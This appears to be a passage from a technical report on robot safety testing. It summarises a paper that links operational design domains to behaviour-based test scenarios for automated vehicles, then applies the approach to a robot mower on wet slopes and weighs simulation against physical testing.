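A specification lists conditions, while a test also needs something for the robot to do. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, propose a way to connect the two for automated vehicles. They list 21 behaviours, eight for motorways, eight for cities and five for depots, and combine them with six layers of conditions: road geometry, signs and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. If $\Omega_i$ is the set of possible values for layer $i$, a behaviour $b$ in conditions $\omega$ gives the scenario family

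$$S(b,\omega)=b\otimes\omega, \qquad \omega\in\Omega_1\times\dots\times\Omega_6.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means only that the tester places the behaviour in those conditions. The main task is to describe each behaviour, including what triggers it, when it begins and ends, what the vehicle has to detect, how to measure success, and which conditions make it harder.

In the worked example, a car must change lanes to avoid an obstacle at night in the rain. The road has three lanes, each 3.6 m wide, and a friction coefficient of 0.6. Another vehicle cuts into the target lane and would collide with the car in 1.5 seconds at the current speeds. To pass the test, the car must keep a minimum time to collision, which Shinde and colleagues raise by an illustrative 20 per cent for rain and darkness. It must also limit its sideways acceleration and settle near the centre of the new lane within 3 seconds.

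Even with only three values per layer, there are $3^6 = 729$ sets of conditions, or 15,309 scenarios for the 21 behaviours. Running each scenario 59 times would take about 900,000 runs. Pairwise testing needs only 12 sets of conditions, or 252 scenarios. Shinde and colleagues mention such methods as a manageable substitute, and note that nobody has published a measure of how completely a set of tests covers the required behaviours.

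The paper presents an illustrative scheme but no test results. Its formula uses conditions from inside the design domain, while the robots in this report mostly have trouble at the edge. Shinde and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks cover handovers and safe stops poorly.

A tester can extend the method past the edge of a home robot's design domain by choosing three values for each limit: one inside the domain, one just past the reaction limit and one past the failure limit. To pass, a robot mower has to mow without a false trip at the first value and reach the end state in its specification at the other two.

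In one scenario, the mower might drive from a 10° slope onto a 14° one, on wet grass and with its battery at 35 per cent. It passes if its blades stop within 2 seconds and it either backs off the slope in at most two attempts or parks and alerts its owner. It fails if it slides further than its own length or restarts its blades on the slope. If it parks safely but the owner can't restart it from its screen, testers would record both a safety pass and a stranding.

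### Simulation and physical tests

Simulation makes large numbers of runs practical, because a simulated robot can fall down the stairs 100,000 times overnight without damaging anything. Testers can also create rare combinations of conditions whenever they need them. Work on the fall-catching arm for stair robots and on the PRISM monitor for humanoids relied on simulation.

But statistics from simulated runs apply only to the simulated robot. For a mower that brakes with all its wheels, a friction coefficient of 0.4 gives a sliding limit of 22°. If the real coefficient is 0.35, the mower slides at 19°, and if it is 0.45, at 24°. An error of 0.05 is easy to make with wet grass, and it shifts the limit by more than the mower's 2° margin. Repeating the simulation a million times with the wrong coefficient would make the result more precise without correcting this error. Simulators also leave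 out effects that nobody thought to model, such as sunlight on a cliff sensor or a rug tassel in a wheel.

Physical tests include even effects nobody has thought of, but only those present in the laboratory. ASTM's grating gives every robot the same grip, so results can be compared between laboratories, but it also makes the slope unlike any lawn. Physical tests are slow, they wear out the robot and the turf, and some are too dangerous to do with people. For example, nobody should test a self-balancing board to failure with a rider on it, and a dummy doesn't lean forward into a hill as a person does.

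A sensible order is to search in simulation for combinations of conditions that the robot handles badly, then sweep the worst of them on a real robot. The first physical sweep should measure something the simulator also predicts, such as the angle at which the mower slides on wet turf. If the prediction is off by 3°, the tester has to correct the friction model before trusting the simulator's other results, and should repeat the comparison on a different kind of grass.
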